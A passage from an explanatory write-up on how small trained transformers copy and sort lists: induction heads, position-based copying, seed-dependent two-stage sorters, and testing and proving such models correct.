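Copying needs extra rules at the start and the end. At SEP, the model hasn't copied anything yet, so a separate rule for markers makes the head fetch the first list item. After the final 1, the only position with a matching label holds SEP, so the lookup finds no list item and the fixed bonus makes the model predict EOS.

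This program uses only ready-made operations from Huang and colleagues' library, such as "one position back" and "equal". The lookup tests for equality, so it treats 8 and 9 as just as different as 8 and 80. It needs no learned table of scores, unlike their sorting program, where "slightly larger" is a matter of degree. The model copied every test list of up to 100 tokens correctly, and 99.1% of those with 101 to 150.

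Copying a list backwards takes only a small change to the loop, which subtracts 1 from i instead of adding 1. Huang and colleagues found a corresponding change in a model trained on this task. They call its lookup "anti-induction" because it has to return the token that comes before the last output in the input list.

### Two matches for one token

In the list [8, 3, 8, 5], the positions holding 3 and 5 both have the label 8. If the head divides its attention equally between them after the model writes the first 8, the logits for 3 and 5 tie.

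If the model picks 5, it then finds SEP after the 5 and stops, so its copy is [8, 5]. If it picks 3, it correctly writes 3 and then 8, but after the second 8 it has to choose between 3 and 5 again. It is now less likely to choose correctly, because the 3 in the output also follows an 8, so two of the three matching positions hold a 3. The model writes 3 again and may go on repeating 8, 3, 8, 3.

The loop avoids this problem because its index is different at the two 8s. Content lookup uses only the value, which is 8 both times, so it has the same problem with repeated values as successor selection.

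### Matching longer runs of tokens

One remedy is to match more than one token. After the model copies the second 8, its last two outputs are 3 and 8. This pair occurs only once in the list, and it is followed by 5.

Huang and colleagues trained models on lists that could repeat tokens but never a pair of neighbouring tokens, and extracted two programs. One stores runs of three tokens in a variable with an entry for every possible run, which would be 3,375,000 entries for a vocabulary of 150 tokens. The other has no such variable and relies only on attention.

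*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a construction in which longer matches require more attention heads. To match the last k tokens, it uses k heads in the first layer, each of which fetches the token a fixed number of places back. A single head in the second layer then compares the runs of tokens. It adds a weight for every place where two runs agree, so a partial match gets a partial score. The full match must therefore score clearly higher than the partial ones, whereas an index identifies a position exactly.

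How long do the runs have to be? Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that for any n, a two-layer transformer exists whose chance of a copying error is smaller than the chance that some run of n tokens occurs twice in the list. If a list has L tokens, each drawn evenly from D symbols, the chance of a repeated run is less than

```
L² / Dⁿ
```

For 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, the bound is 20% for runs of four and 0.8% for runs of five. With only two symbols, the runs must have 24 tokens before the bound drops below 1%. Longer runs are feasible in theory because the vectors only have to grow in proportion to the run length and the logarithm of the alphabet size.

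This guarantee is weaker than the loop's because it covers a typical list from a given source, not every list. If the source often produces repeated runs, the bound guarantees little.

To find out whether trained models work this way, Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer with about 160 million parameters on random strings of letters. They then planted duplicates in the test strings by overwriting one run of letters with a copy of another. Accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four letters and began to fall at five. A simple program that matches runs of five letters made errors at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model relied on something like five-letter matches, although the researchers inferred it from the model's errors, not its weights.

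The same model, trained on strings of at most 50 letters, copied strings of up to 1,000 almost perfectly. Content lookup can therefore work far beyond the training length if the tokens are varied enough. Huang and colleagues tried random lists of only two symbols, and even their best model failed to copy any list of more than 100 tokens correctly.

### Induction heads in language models

Elhage and colleagues found this kind of lookup in two-layer language models in 2021, well before anyone extracted it as a program. It uses two attention heads. The first labels each token with the one before it. The second, in a later layer, is what they called an *induction head*. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the induction head uses those labels to attend to the earlier B and raises B's logit.

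Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 transformers and saw induction heads form during a short period early in training. They suggested that in large models, these heads also match tokens that are similar rather than identical, such as the same word in two languages. They had causal evidence for small attention-only models, but described much of their evidence for large models as correlational.

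Later work supports the idea of looser matches. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied four language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and identified two kinds of copying head. *Token* heads attend to the next token to copy. *Concept* heads attend to the end of the next word, where the model tends to store the word's meaning. The researchers then disabled heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with averages.

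With its token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it still copied lists of English words. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a four-line Python loop as an equivalent single line. The results were less clear for Pythia, one of the four models. A copying loop can't paraphrase its input, because it moves symbols without regard to their meaning.

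Exact matches also don't explain all the choices copying heads make in ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examines 16 heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A rule that picks the occurrence preceded by the longest run of tokens that matches the current context agreed with the heads only about half the time.

Ambiguous matches don't cause all copying errors. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had to continue a random sequence of tokens that had already appeared once. Random tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000 rarely form the same pair twice, yet the models did worse on longer sequences, even within their training length. Models with an added copying component continued the sequences almost perfectly and used far fewer induction heads. Dispersion may contribute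 to the ordinary models' decline, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### Copying by position

A model could also find the next item by its position, as the loop does. When the model copies the list above, [8, 3, 5, 1], it reaches position 7 and writes 5 next, which it copies from position 3, four places back. The distance is four at every step. In this format, it always equals the length of the list, so copying a list of 100 items requires looking back 100 places.

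Stepping through a list with an index is awkward for transformers, because the usual ways of encoding position make it easy to look back a fixed distance but not one that changes from list to list. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that a one-layer transformer can't copy every string of up to five binary digits if its attention scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens. This result covers one-layer models with RoPE, the most common position encoding in current language models. Two layers are enough, because the first can work out how far each token is from a marker and the second can use those distances to line up the list with the copy.

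Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer model on this principle in *Copying Under Repetition*. Four heads in its first layer attend to the most recent marker, either the one before the list or the one before the copy. Each head records the distance to that marker like a clock hand, and the four hands return to their starting points after 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps respectively. For the seventeenth token after a marker, the hands are at 2, 3, 6 and 4.

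Suppose the model has written 17 items. The second layer moves all four hands forward by one step, to 3, 4, 7 and 5, and attends to the eighteenth list position, which has these readings. This is close to "add 1 to i", except that the model calculates the number from the position of its last output instead of storing it. If the list has only 17 items, the eighteenth position holds the end marker, so the model uses the same rule to stop.

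Guo and colleagues fixed the clocks in advance but let training find the other weights. They trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters and compared the model with six-layer models that used standard encodings. ALiBi lowers attention scores with distance, while Hard-ALiBi, which Jelassi and colleagues also used, limits some heads to the most recent tokens. The table shows the percentage of strings copied without error at a length of just under 2,000, averaged over three training runs:

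| Position encoding | Random letters | Long runs of letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Distance from marker | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Strings of a single repeated letter are hard to copy because the model has to know when to stop. Content lookup always finds the right next letter, but the last few tokens don't show how many letters remain. Guo and colleagues proved a related limit for models without position information and for some versions of ALiBi. If such a model adds up its attention terms one by one and rounds each sum, then beyond some number of identical tokens, adding another doesn't change the logits. A model that has correctly written that many letters can't stop in the right place, even if its vectors are made larger.

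The clocks' combined readings repeat after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps, so the first item looks the same as item 5,006. The model copied about 98% of random strings between 2,008 and 5,000 letters long, but only 0.35% of those with 5,008 letters. This sharp drop at the predicted length is strong evidence that the model used the clocks. An ordinary program's index can also run out of values, but a 32-bit index has about 4.3 billion. More clocks would extend the model's range, but each would need its own head.

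Wen and colleagues instead gave each token a row and a column. If the list and its copy are on separate lines, each item is in the same column as its copy, whatever the length of the list. A one-layer model with this encoding, trained on up to 100 tokens, copied strings up to a thousand times as long. But the encoding depends on line breaks to mark the rows, and it loses most of this advantage with another separator. Another version learns where the rows begin.

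### What do current language models do?

Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copy binary strings and lists of measurements that rise and fall periodically. All three made many errors on inputs well within the length they can process, and more on longer ones. The researchers also repeated a short block until the string reached a length of 1,000, then changed some of the tokens at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the blocks stayed intact. An index loop would copy all these strings equally well, whereas content lookup has trouble when the same run occurs in many places.

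Guo and colleagues also found that language models often failed to copy long runs of one letter, even when they could copy random letters almost perfectly. When Qwen3.5 models had to copy 300 identical letters, one answer was too long, one was too short and one was empty.

Wen and colleagues conjecture from the effects of length and repetition that language models mix copying by position with content lookup. They looked for direct evidence in a small two-layer RoPE model. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the list, as copying by position requires, and some went to tokens a fixed distance back, as in the labelling step of content lookup. In the second layer, the model attended to the right item but also to wrong ones nearby.

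This makes a mixture plausible for the small model. For the large models, the only evidence is their errors, which could have several causes. For example, language models often combine several characters into a single token, which makes a long run of one letter harder to track. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing symbols that each model processes as separate tokens, and still saw the decline.

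The training lists also affect which method a model learns. Wen and colleagues trained small models on evenly mixed binary strings. The models copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings dominated by one symbol, which suggests they used content lookup. After long training on the unbalanced strings, the models copied all kinds well, but only up to the training length. Content lookup has a practical advantage for language models, which train on ordinary text, because it can continue a quotation from any point in a document without a marker to count from.

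### The loop outside the model

The model steps through the list in the sense that the surrounding program runs it once for each token, but this loop doesn't provide an index. Instead of a counter, the model uses the value of its last output when it copies by content lookup, and that output's distance from the marker when it copies by position.

The next table compares the methods on four lists, assuming that every match is exact and that equally good matches get equal attention:

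| List | Index loop | Match last token | Match last two tokens | Distance from marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [8, 3, 5, 1] | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| [8, 3, 8, 5] | Correct | Tie after 8 | Correct | Correct |
| [8, 3, 5, 8, 3, 1] | Correct | Tie after 3 | Tie after 8, 3 | Correct |
| [4, 4, 4, 4] | Correct | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop | Correct |

A repeated token causes a tie only if the tokens that follow it differ. In the third list, a 3 follows both 8s, so the repeated 8 doesn't cause a tie.

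The methods also differ after a mistake. Suppose a model copying [8, 3, 5, 1] writes 5 in second place. Content lookup continues from the 5 and returns [8, 5, 1], which omits the 3. Copying by position continues with the third item and returns [8, 5, 5, 1], where only the second item is wrong. The index loop would recover in the same way, since a wrong value in B[2] doesn't affect what it reads next.

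## Do two training runs produce the same procedure?

Two training runs on the same task can produce models that sort equally well in the usual test but work differently inside and fail on different lists. A programmer who chooses selection sort determines how the program behaves on lists of every length. But someone who trains a transformer chooses only the task, the architecture and the example lists. The starting weights are random and depend on a *seed*, a number that starts the random number generator, and a different seed can lead to a different procedure.

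### One working attention layer or two

One attention layer with one head is enough to sort lists without repeats, but Gatmiry and colleagues used models with two layers, each with one head and an MLP. The models had no position information. The researchers trained every model on the same lists of 16 different numbers, in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

The researchers then removed only the second attention layer from models that sorted perfectly. Some models still sorted every list, while the others sorted almost none. Removing only the first attention layer ruined sorting in every model.

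Gatmiry and colleagues call a model *two-stage* if it needs its second attention layer and *single-stage* if it doesn't. A single-stage model relies on its first attention layer to pick out a few numbers, and the researchers hypothesize that later parts of the network then choose among them. A single-stage model's second attention layer almost never attends to the number the model is about to write.

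In a two-stage model, both attention layers attend to the next number, but the second does so more reliably. At average gaps, the correct number gets the most attention about 86% of the time in the first layer and about 99.5% of the time in the second. Both layers also spread their attention less widely than the first layer of a single-stage model. At the training length, an average of about 1.5 tokens get more than 4% of the attention in each layer, compared with 3.6 in the single-stage model's first layer.

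Both kinds of model carry out successor selection, so describing them at that level doesn't distinguish them. Their accuracy on random lists of 16 numbers doesn't either, because it is perfect for both.

Researchers have found similar splits in other tasks. Gatmiry and colleagues cite work showing that networks learn either of two procedures, depending partly on their architecture, for addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on ordinary addition with different random seeds fell into two clusters of accuracy instead of spreading around an average.

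### How two layers divide the gaps

The two layers of a two-stage model seem to specialize by the size of the gap between the last output and the next number. The first layer mostly handles small gaps, while the second handles much larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and test it in three ways.

As the gap grows, the first layer attends less to the input list and more to SEP and the numbers already written. None of these can be the next number, so the first layer becomes less useful.

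With the second attention layer removed, the two-stage models failed on whole lists, but most still predicted the next number correctly whenever the gap was 1. A minority failed even at a gap of 1, so two-stage models also differ from one another. Accuracy without the second layer also depended on the size of the last output. For a gap of 1, it was near chance after small numbers and close to perfect after numbers above about 250. For a gap of 10, it leveled off at about 70%, and for a gap of 50 it stayed near zero.

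Removing a layer gives the rest of the network inputs unlike any from training, so some of the errors could come from the disruption itself. The third test partly avoids this problem by redirecting attention without removing anything. In this test, which the researchers call *hijacking*, they forced one layer to attend to a wrong number from the list and checked whether the model then predicted that number. When they hijacked the first layer, they changed only the path that bypasses the second attention layer, so the second layer's input stayed the same.

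The results are averages over 23 two-stage models with lists of 32 numbers and a vocabulary of 512. At a gap of 1, hijacking either layer could change the prediction, though success rates varied widely between models. In about 20% of cases, either intervention alone worked on the same list. The researchers compare this to a vote in which both layers influence the result. At a gap of 10, hijacking the first layer worked much less often, and at a gap of 20 it almost never worked. Hijacking the second layer still worked nearly every time.

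### Narrowing the search

Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that at medium gaps, the first layer's upper limit narrows the second layer's search.

Suppose the model has just written 250, and the list also contains 262, 270 and 400. If the first layer attends to 270, which is not the next number, the second layer can still use it to narrow the search to the range from 250 to 270, where it finds 262. The second layer's scores then only have to rank about 20 possible values correctly, whereas a single layer would need scores that fall steadily across the whole vocabulary. In the weights, the first layer's scores are noisy across the vocabulary, while the second layer's are smoother within the narrower range.

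To test this, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number after the output 250 and recorded which number the second layer then favoured. The favoured number usually lay between 250 and the chosen one. It rose as they raised the chosen number, then levelled off at about 300. The effect came almost entirely from the first layer's result at the position of the last output, not from its results at the positions of the input numbers.

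Attention usually covers several numbers at once, so the researchers also divided the first layer's attention equally among two, three or four numbers. The second layer then followed the smallest of them rather than their average. This helps with sorting because the smallest candidate above the last output is closest to the right answer.

These experiments show that the second layer responds to an imposed limit. They are weaker evidence that this is why two-stage models handle longer lists, and the researchers say only that it may contribute. The pattern also does not hold at very small gaps.

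### Why single-stage models fail on longer lists

Two-stage models trained on 16 numbers stay almost perfectly accurate on lists up to the size of the vocabulary, while single-stage models get worse. Gatmiry and colleagues mainly attribute this to the smaller gaps in longer lists.

If K different numbers come from a vocabulary of N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). The share of gaps that are exactly 1 is K/N. With a vocabulary of 256, this gives:

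| Numbers in the list | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 15.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Share of gaps equal to 1 | 6% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

A list of 16 numbers contains on average about one pair of numbers that differ by 1, such as 53 and 54, so these pairs are common in training. Long runs are rare. The chance that all 16 numbers are consecutive is about 2 in 10^23, so a model will almost certainly never see such a list among its 246 million training examples. A list of 256 numbers has to contain the whole vocabulary, so its numbers are always consecutive.

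If small gaps between numbers cause errors, models should also make errors on a short list of consecutive numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues report that single-stage models can't sort such lists, while two-stage models can. For a textbook sort, the numbers 101 to 116 in random order are no harder than any other 16 numbers.

However, the failure depends on the training length. In the researchers' further tests, single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of the predictions right on 32 consecutive numbers. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of the lists would be entirely correct. But single-stage models trained on lists of 64, in which small gaps are common, made no errors on 64 consecutive numbers. Two-stage models made none at any training length from 12 upward.

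The spread of attention fits this explanation. At eight times the training length, about 8.7 tokens get more than 4% of the attention in the first layer of a single-stage model, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage model. The number of such tokens grows faster in the second layer, reaching about 6 at sixteen times the training length, but at that length most gaps are small enough for the first layer to handle. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that small gaps also connect confusion between close numbers with blurred attention on long lists, two problems that Yan and colleagues had reported separately.

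Longer training lists also reduced the widest gap a model could handle. The researchers tested every model on lists with one wide gap, and each model handled gaps up to some size and then failed abruptly. Two-stage models usually handled wider gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

Even two-stage models varied in how well they handled long lists when they were trained on lists of fewer than 16 numbers, and none was perfect. Among those trained on lists of only four numbers, models whose first layer attended more to the input list at a gap of 1 tended to be more accurate at length 256, with a correlation of 0.77. This supports the idea that specialization by gap matters, but it doesn't establish that specialization causes the better results.

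### Exceptions to the pattern

Single-stage models can also sort longer lists correctly if they have a second head. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer models with two heads per layer in a setup where every model turned out to be single-stage, and all of them succeeded on longer lists. One-layer models with two heads did too. The failure on longer lists is therefore specific to models that rely on one layer with one head. In every run, the two-head models used both heads to sort. Either head would have been large enough to sort alone, but removing one ruined the model's sorting.

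Huang and colleagues extracted a program from a one-layer, one-head sorter, which is a different kind of exception because it sorted lists three times as long as any in training. This may be because it trained on many numbers that were close together. In its longest training lists, the average gap was only about 3.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten models per task, each with a different seed. All ten sorting models handled longer lists, and removing the unneeded parts left the same connections in each, although the programs extracted from them came in two versions. Copying varied more across seeds. Seven of the ten models copied longer lists correctly, and the researchers found three different programs. So the seed matters more for some tasks and setups than for others.

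Using both attention layers doesn't guarantee success on longer lists either. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained two-layer sorters on lists of up to 20 numbers, with repeats allowed. The models sorted every test list at the training lengths but less than 1% of lists with 100 numbers. After the second attention layer, the vector at an output position pointed to both the last output and the next larger number in the list, and the final MLP suppressed the last output. Gatmiry and colleagues think this resembles their two-stage solution. Awasthi and Gupta's training lists were quite different, though, since 80% had at most five numbers.

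Awasthi and Gupta improved the result by alternating training between sorting and a simpler task, in which the model had to name the successor of a given list item. Accuracy on lists of 100 rose to 52%, and to 93% when a tenth of the training lists also contained more repeats. Adding a task of counting repeated numbers instead gave worse results than training on sorting alone. They conjecture that an added task helps most if it matches the procedure the network already tends to learn.

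### Choosing the procedure through the starting weights

A researcher who wants a two-stage sorter could train many models and keep the ones that work on long lists. Gatmiry and colleagues found a way to influence the outcome in advance. They normally drew the starting weights in both layers from a random distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Making one layer's starting weights slightly larger was enough to determine the result. They trained 100 models for each setting, with a vocabulary of 128:

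| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

The researchers offer a plausible explanation but don't test it directly. Larger starting weights produce larger adjustments early in training, so the layer with the larger weights develops useful structure first. If this is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second attention layer contributes. The loss is then already low, so further training changes the second layer little.

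The steered models mostly kept the behaviour of their type on longer lists, but some models with a larger second layer did worse than ordinary two-stage models. The worst seemed to rely too much on the second layer, without the usual division of work by gap.

Changing the scale of the starting weights in both layers together had a less regular effect. About half the models were two-stage when the weights started very small, and nearly all were single-stage when they started very large. At some scales in between, most models were two-stage, and at others most were single-stage.

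Two-stage models were also more common with larger vocabularies. Nearly all models with a vocabulary of 64 were single-stage, while most with a vocabulary of 512 were two-stage. Larger vectors had the opposite effect. With a vocabulary of 256, every model with 32-entry vectors was two-stage, and none with 80-entry vectors was. The researchers hypothesize that models use the second layer when a single layer has difficulty separating neighbouring numbers, either because there are many numbers or because the vectors are small.

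With four layers, more outcomes were possible. Among 50 models with equal starting scales, some needed two attention layers, some three and some all four, but none worked with only one. When the researchers halved the starting scale of the last three layers, 14 of the 50 models needed only the first. Only these 14 failed on longer lists.

Training overwrites a transformer's starting weights, but a difference between 0.010 and 0.012 in the starting weights can still determine whether the finished model sorts a list of 128 numbers. A textbook sort has no such dependence. If a program overwrites a variable before using it, the earlier value has no effect on the result.

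### When the simpler solution is better

The two-stage solution is more complicated than sorting requires, but it works better on long lists. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of model on a closely related task, reporting only the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Again, some models needed the second attention layer and others didn't, but this time the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

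The two solutions have different weaknesses. Two-stage models make errors when many numbers are close to the minimum. Such lists become common as length increases: the second-smallest number is on average about 240 larger than the smallest in a random list of 16, but only about 16 larger in a list of 256. Single-stage models handle such lists better but have more difficulty with duplicates. The researchers suggest that the additional layer may help provide the larger lead in attention scores that duplicates require.

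The third task was making change. The model receives a set of coin values and a target, then repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits and writes the remainder. With coins of 1, 5 and 10 and a target of 17, it should write 7, 2, 1, 0. Each step is a search for the largest coin up to some limit, similar to the search for the next larger number in sorting. Models that relied more on the second layer again tended to do better on larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker than in sorting and the models didn't fall into two clear groups.

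A model's performance on longer inputs therefore depends on whether the inputs its solution handles badly become more common as length increases. The number of layers it uses doesn't predict that performance. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the seed has a similar effect in larger models trained on natural data.

### How the training lists shape the heads

The gaps in the training lists also affect how heads within one layer divide the work. Urdshals and Urdshals studied this in McDougall's two-head sorter. In the original setup, where the average gap is 4.7, the model learns to sort within the first few hundred steps, and at that stage both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the vocabulary is split into separate blocks, and each head copies only the numbers in its own blocks. Urdshals and Urdshals call this *vocabulary-splitting*.

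They hypothesize that block size depends on how steeply attention scores fall from one number to the next. Small gaps require steep slopes, and a head can have steeper slopes, relative to the size of its weights, if each block covers a shorter range. Training on lists with smaller gaps should therefore lead to steeper slopes and smaller blocks. Across datasets with average gaps from about 2 to about 18, the average slope multiplied by the average gap stayed nearly constant, as the hypothesis predicts.

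The researchers then removed lists with wide gaps from the training data until the average gap was 2.2. The heads began to divide the vocabulary as before, but one head's blocks gradually shrank. In the end, that head lowered the logit of each number it attended to, while the other head copied the whole range of numbers. Earlier work had found such *copy-suppressing* heads in OpenAI's GPT-2.

Removing the suppressing head did not affect accuracy, but it raised the loss slightly because the model became less confident in its correct answers. A test that only counts correctly sorted lists would therefore not detect this head.

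To separate the effect of the average gap from that of its variation, Urdshals and Urdshals built lists from gaps of at least 2 and changed only the largest gap they allowed:

| Largest gap allowed | Average gap | Variance of the gaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | 4.0 to 5.1 | 2.0 to 6.8 | One head does nearly all the work |
| 12 to 19 | 5.1 to 5.2 | 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copies and the other suppresses |
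| 21 or more | 5.2 | 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads divide the vocabulary |

More varied gaps thus seem to make a second head more useful. But the average gap and the variance don't fully determine the result. An average of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 led to a suppressing head when lists had ten numbers, but with almost the same values (2.2 and 2.3) and 23 numbers per list, one head did nearly all the sorting.

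The seed may matter too. Urdshals and Urdshals tried three seeds for the original setup, and only the number of blocks changed, by at most one. For some other datasets, different seeds led to different types of head, and the researchers list the most common type. They don't expect their main findings to depend on the seed, but they haven't checked this systematically.

The order of training can also affect which procedure a model learns. A model whose heads had divided the vocabulary developed a suppressing head after further training on lists with small gaps. But in a model that already had a suppressing head, the head kept suppressing after further training on the original lists.

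## How can one know whether a trained sorter is correct?

A loop invariant proves that selection sort works on every list. The trained sorters described so far have no such proof, so confidence in them has to come from tests, a check of every possible input, or a guarantee derived from the weights.

### Testing on random lists

Qi and Zhong first tested their all-at-once model on 4,000 random lists and 4,000 harder ones with more repeats, and it sorted them all. They then generated a million more of the harder kind and found two that it failed to sort. If the model fails on about 2 such lists in a million, a test of 4,000 lists will miss the problem more than 99% of the time. A perfect score on 4,000 lists is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,300.

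Qi and Zhong published these two failures and two examples from their one-at-a-time model:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | One 0, seven 9s | One 0, one **5**, six 9s |
| All at once | Two 8s, eight 9s | One 8, nine 9s |
| One at a time | Five 1s, five 9s | Five 1s, one **8**, four 9s |
| One at a time | Six 8s, four 9s | Seven 8s, three 9s |

All four outputs are in ascending order, so a test that checked only the order would pass them. But none is a rearrangement of its input, and two contain a digit that wasn't in the list. Sorting by swapping guarantees that the output is a rearrangement of the input, which is half of what makes a sort correct, and these models lack that guarantee.

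A user can check each of a trained sorter's outputs with a short program that tests whether the numbers are in ascending order and whether each appears as often as it does in the input. Passing this test shows that the output is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the sorter will be correct on other inputs.

The four inputs also each contain exactly two different digits. Qi and Zhong think that more training on such lists would probably remove the all-at-once model's failures. If each digit is drawn evenly from 0 to 9, only about 1 list of ten digits in 217,000 has exactly two different values, so a tester who used only lists drawn this way would hardly ever try one. The harder lists that Qi and Zhong used were much better for finding the problem.

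Some failures are too rare for random testing to find in practice. The single-stage sorters that Gatmiry and colleagues trained on lists of 16 numbers can't sort runs of consecutive numbers. With a vocabulary of 256, only 241 of the roughly 10^25 possible selections are such runs, so a computer testing a billion random lists per second would need more than a million years, on average, to draw one. Someone who suspects that the sorter fails when numbers are close together can test such a run immediately.

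Lists with wide gaps between neighbouring numbers are a less extreme case. McDougall reports that his puzzle model fails on them, and he attributes this to how rare they are in its training data. The model sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 50. Only about 1 random list in 2,200 has a gap of 30 or more once sorted, so a test of 4,000 lists would include about two. Even if the model failed on both, its measured accuracy would still be 99.95%.

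The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, faces the same difficulty in studying rare catastrophic behaviour. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, random sampling is an extremely slow way to estimate how often a rare event happens.

How much a sorter's rare failures matter depends on what people use it for. A test on random lists gives a fair estimate of accuracy on other random lists. That estimate may not hold for someone sorting invoice numbers, whose first batch may contain a run of consecutive numbers, which is rare in random lists.

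### Checking every list

If there are few enough possible inputs, one can test them all. Qi and Zhong's model for sorting ten different numbers passed "all possible cases up to reordering". This means that it passed on all 3,003 selections of numbers, but not on all of their roughly 10.9 billion possible orderings. The test covers the remaining orderings only if the order of the input has no effect on the model's output.

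In a one-layer model that writes one number at a time, this is nearly true for a simple reason. The prediction comes from SEP or from the last output, and the head adds up contributions from all the tokens in view. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Order therefore has no effect at all under three conditions:

- A number's position in the input doesn't change its attention score, or changes the scores of all input numbers by the same amount.
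- Its position doesn't change what it adds to the logits.
- The arithmetic is exact. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same terms in a different order can change the last digits, which matters if two logits are almost tied.

Qi and Zhong found that position vectors make the same contribution to the logits at every position, which fits the second condition. The first condition holds only approximately, since they describe the effect of an input number's position on the attention scores as "minimal" rather than zero. A small effect could change the prediction on a list where the correct number's logit is only slightly higher than the next highest.

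One could close this gap by calculating the largest change that any reordering could cause and showing that it is always smaller than the right number's lead, or by running all 10.9 billion inputs. Qi and Zhong's training program processed about 25,600 lists a second. At that speed the full check would take five days, though it would probably take less because most of the training time went into generating the lists.

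The shortcut of ignoring input order doesn't work for every sorter. Gatmiry and colleagues gave their two-layer models no position information, but causal attention lets each input position attend to the numbers before it. After the first layer, the vector at that position can depend on which numbers came earlier, so the second layer's scores can depend on the order. An all-at-once model needs position information because position k has to output the k-th item, and the input number at position k also affects the query there. Qi and Zhong's all-at-once model has 184,755 possible inputs if one ignores order and 11.1 billion if one doesn't, and only checking all 11.1 billion would be conclusive.

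A sorter that takes 16 numbers from 256 has about 2 × 10^38 possible inputs, too many to run. A solver can sometimes check a large set of inputs without running each one. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) applies this to models built so that their trained weights can be converted into a discrete program. It translates the model's operations into logical constraints and uses the solver Z3 to search for an input of a given length that violates the specification. If Z3 proves that none exists, the model is correct at that length.

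For sorting, the specification requires the output to be in ascending order and have the same contents as the input. For ordering by frequency, the same work checks only some necessary conditions and notes that a model could meet them and still handle ties incorrectly. The result also applies only to one set of trained weights and a stated range of inputs.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

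An ordinary softmax model has no yes-or-no steps to translate, but an explanation of how it works can still shorten the check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for models that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a simpler task than sorting. They trained 151 models, each with a different seed, one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all lists.

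The weights show a procedure much like one step of successor selection. Attention scores rise by about 1.24 for each step up in value, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The OV circuit copies the attended number, and position has almost no effect.

A proof in this method has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never returns more than the model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights. This theorem has to be proved only once. The second part is a record of running the calculation on a particular model, which gives a *lower bound*, a number that the model's accuracy is at least as high as. Since the theorem is short compared with the calculation, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much computation it needs.

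The longest proof simply runs the model on all 64^4 lists, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding.

A shorter one uses the fact that attention adds up separate contributions. Take the list [5, 2, 9, 3], where the model makes its prediction at the last position. Suppose that the 9 adds 10 to its own lead over some wrong answer, while the final 3 lowers that lead by 1, a 5 lowers it by 3 and a 2 lowers it by 1. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores positions.)

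| List | Lead of the 9 |
|---|---|
| [5, 5, 9, 3] | 10 − 1 − 3 − 3 = 3 |
| [2, 2, 9, 3] | 10 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 7 |
| [5, 2, 9, 3] | 10 − 1 − 3 − 1 = 5 |

Softmax would also divide each lead by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign. The lead in the mixed list is the average of the other two, so if the 9 leads in both simpler lists, it also leads in the mixed one. The calculation therefore only has to cover lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64^3, or about 262,000, such combinations. For each one, the calculation checks every possible number of copies and assumes the least favourable order.

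This proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% and takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every list. The missing 4.6 percentage points are mostly lists that the model gets right but the proof doesn't cover. A list counts as a failure if the model fails on any of its simpler versions, even if it would get the list itself right.

The shorter proof saves more computation on longer lists, because the number of three-value combinations stays the same. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every possible list would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The shorter proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%. The models' true accuracy, estimated from samples, was about 99.5%.

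### What the explanation leaves out

Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. Those that relied more on the explanation were generally shorter, but their guarantees were weaker:

| Proof | Operations, approximately | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
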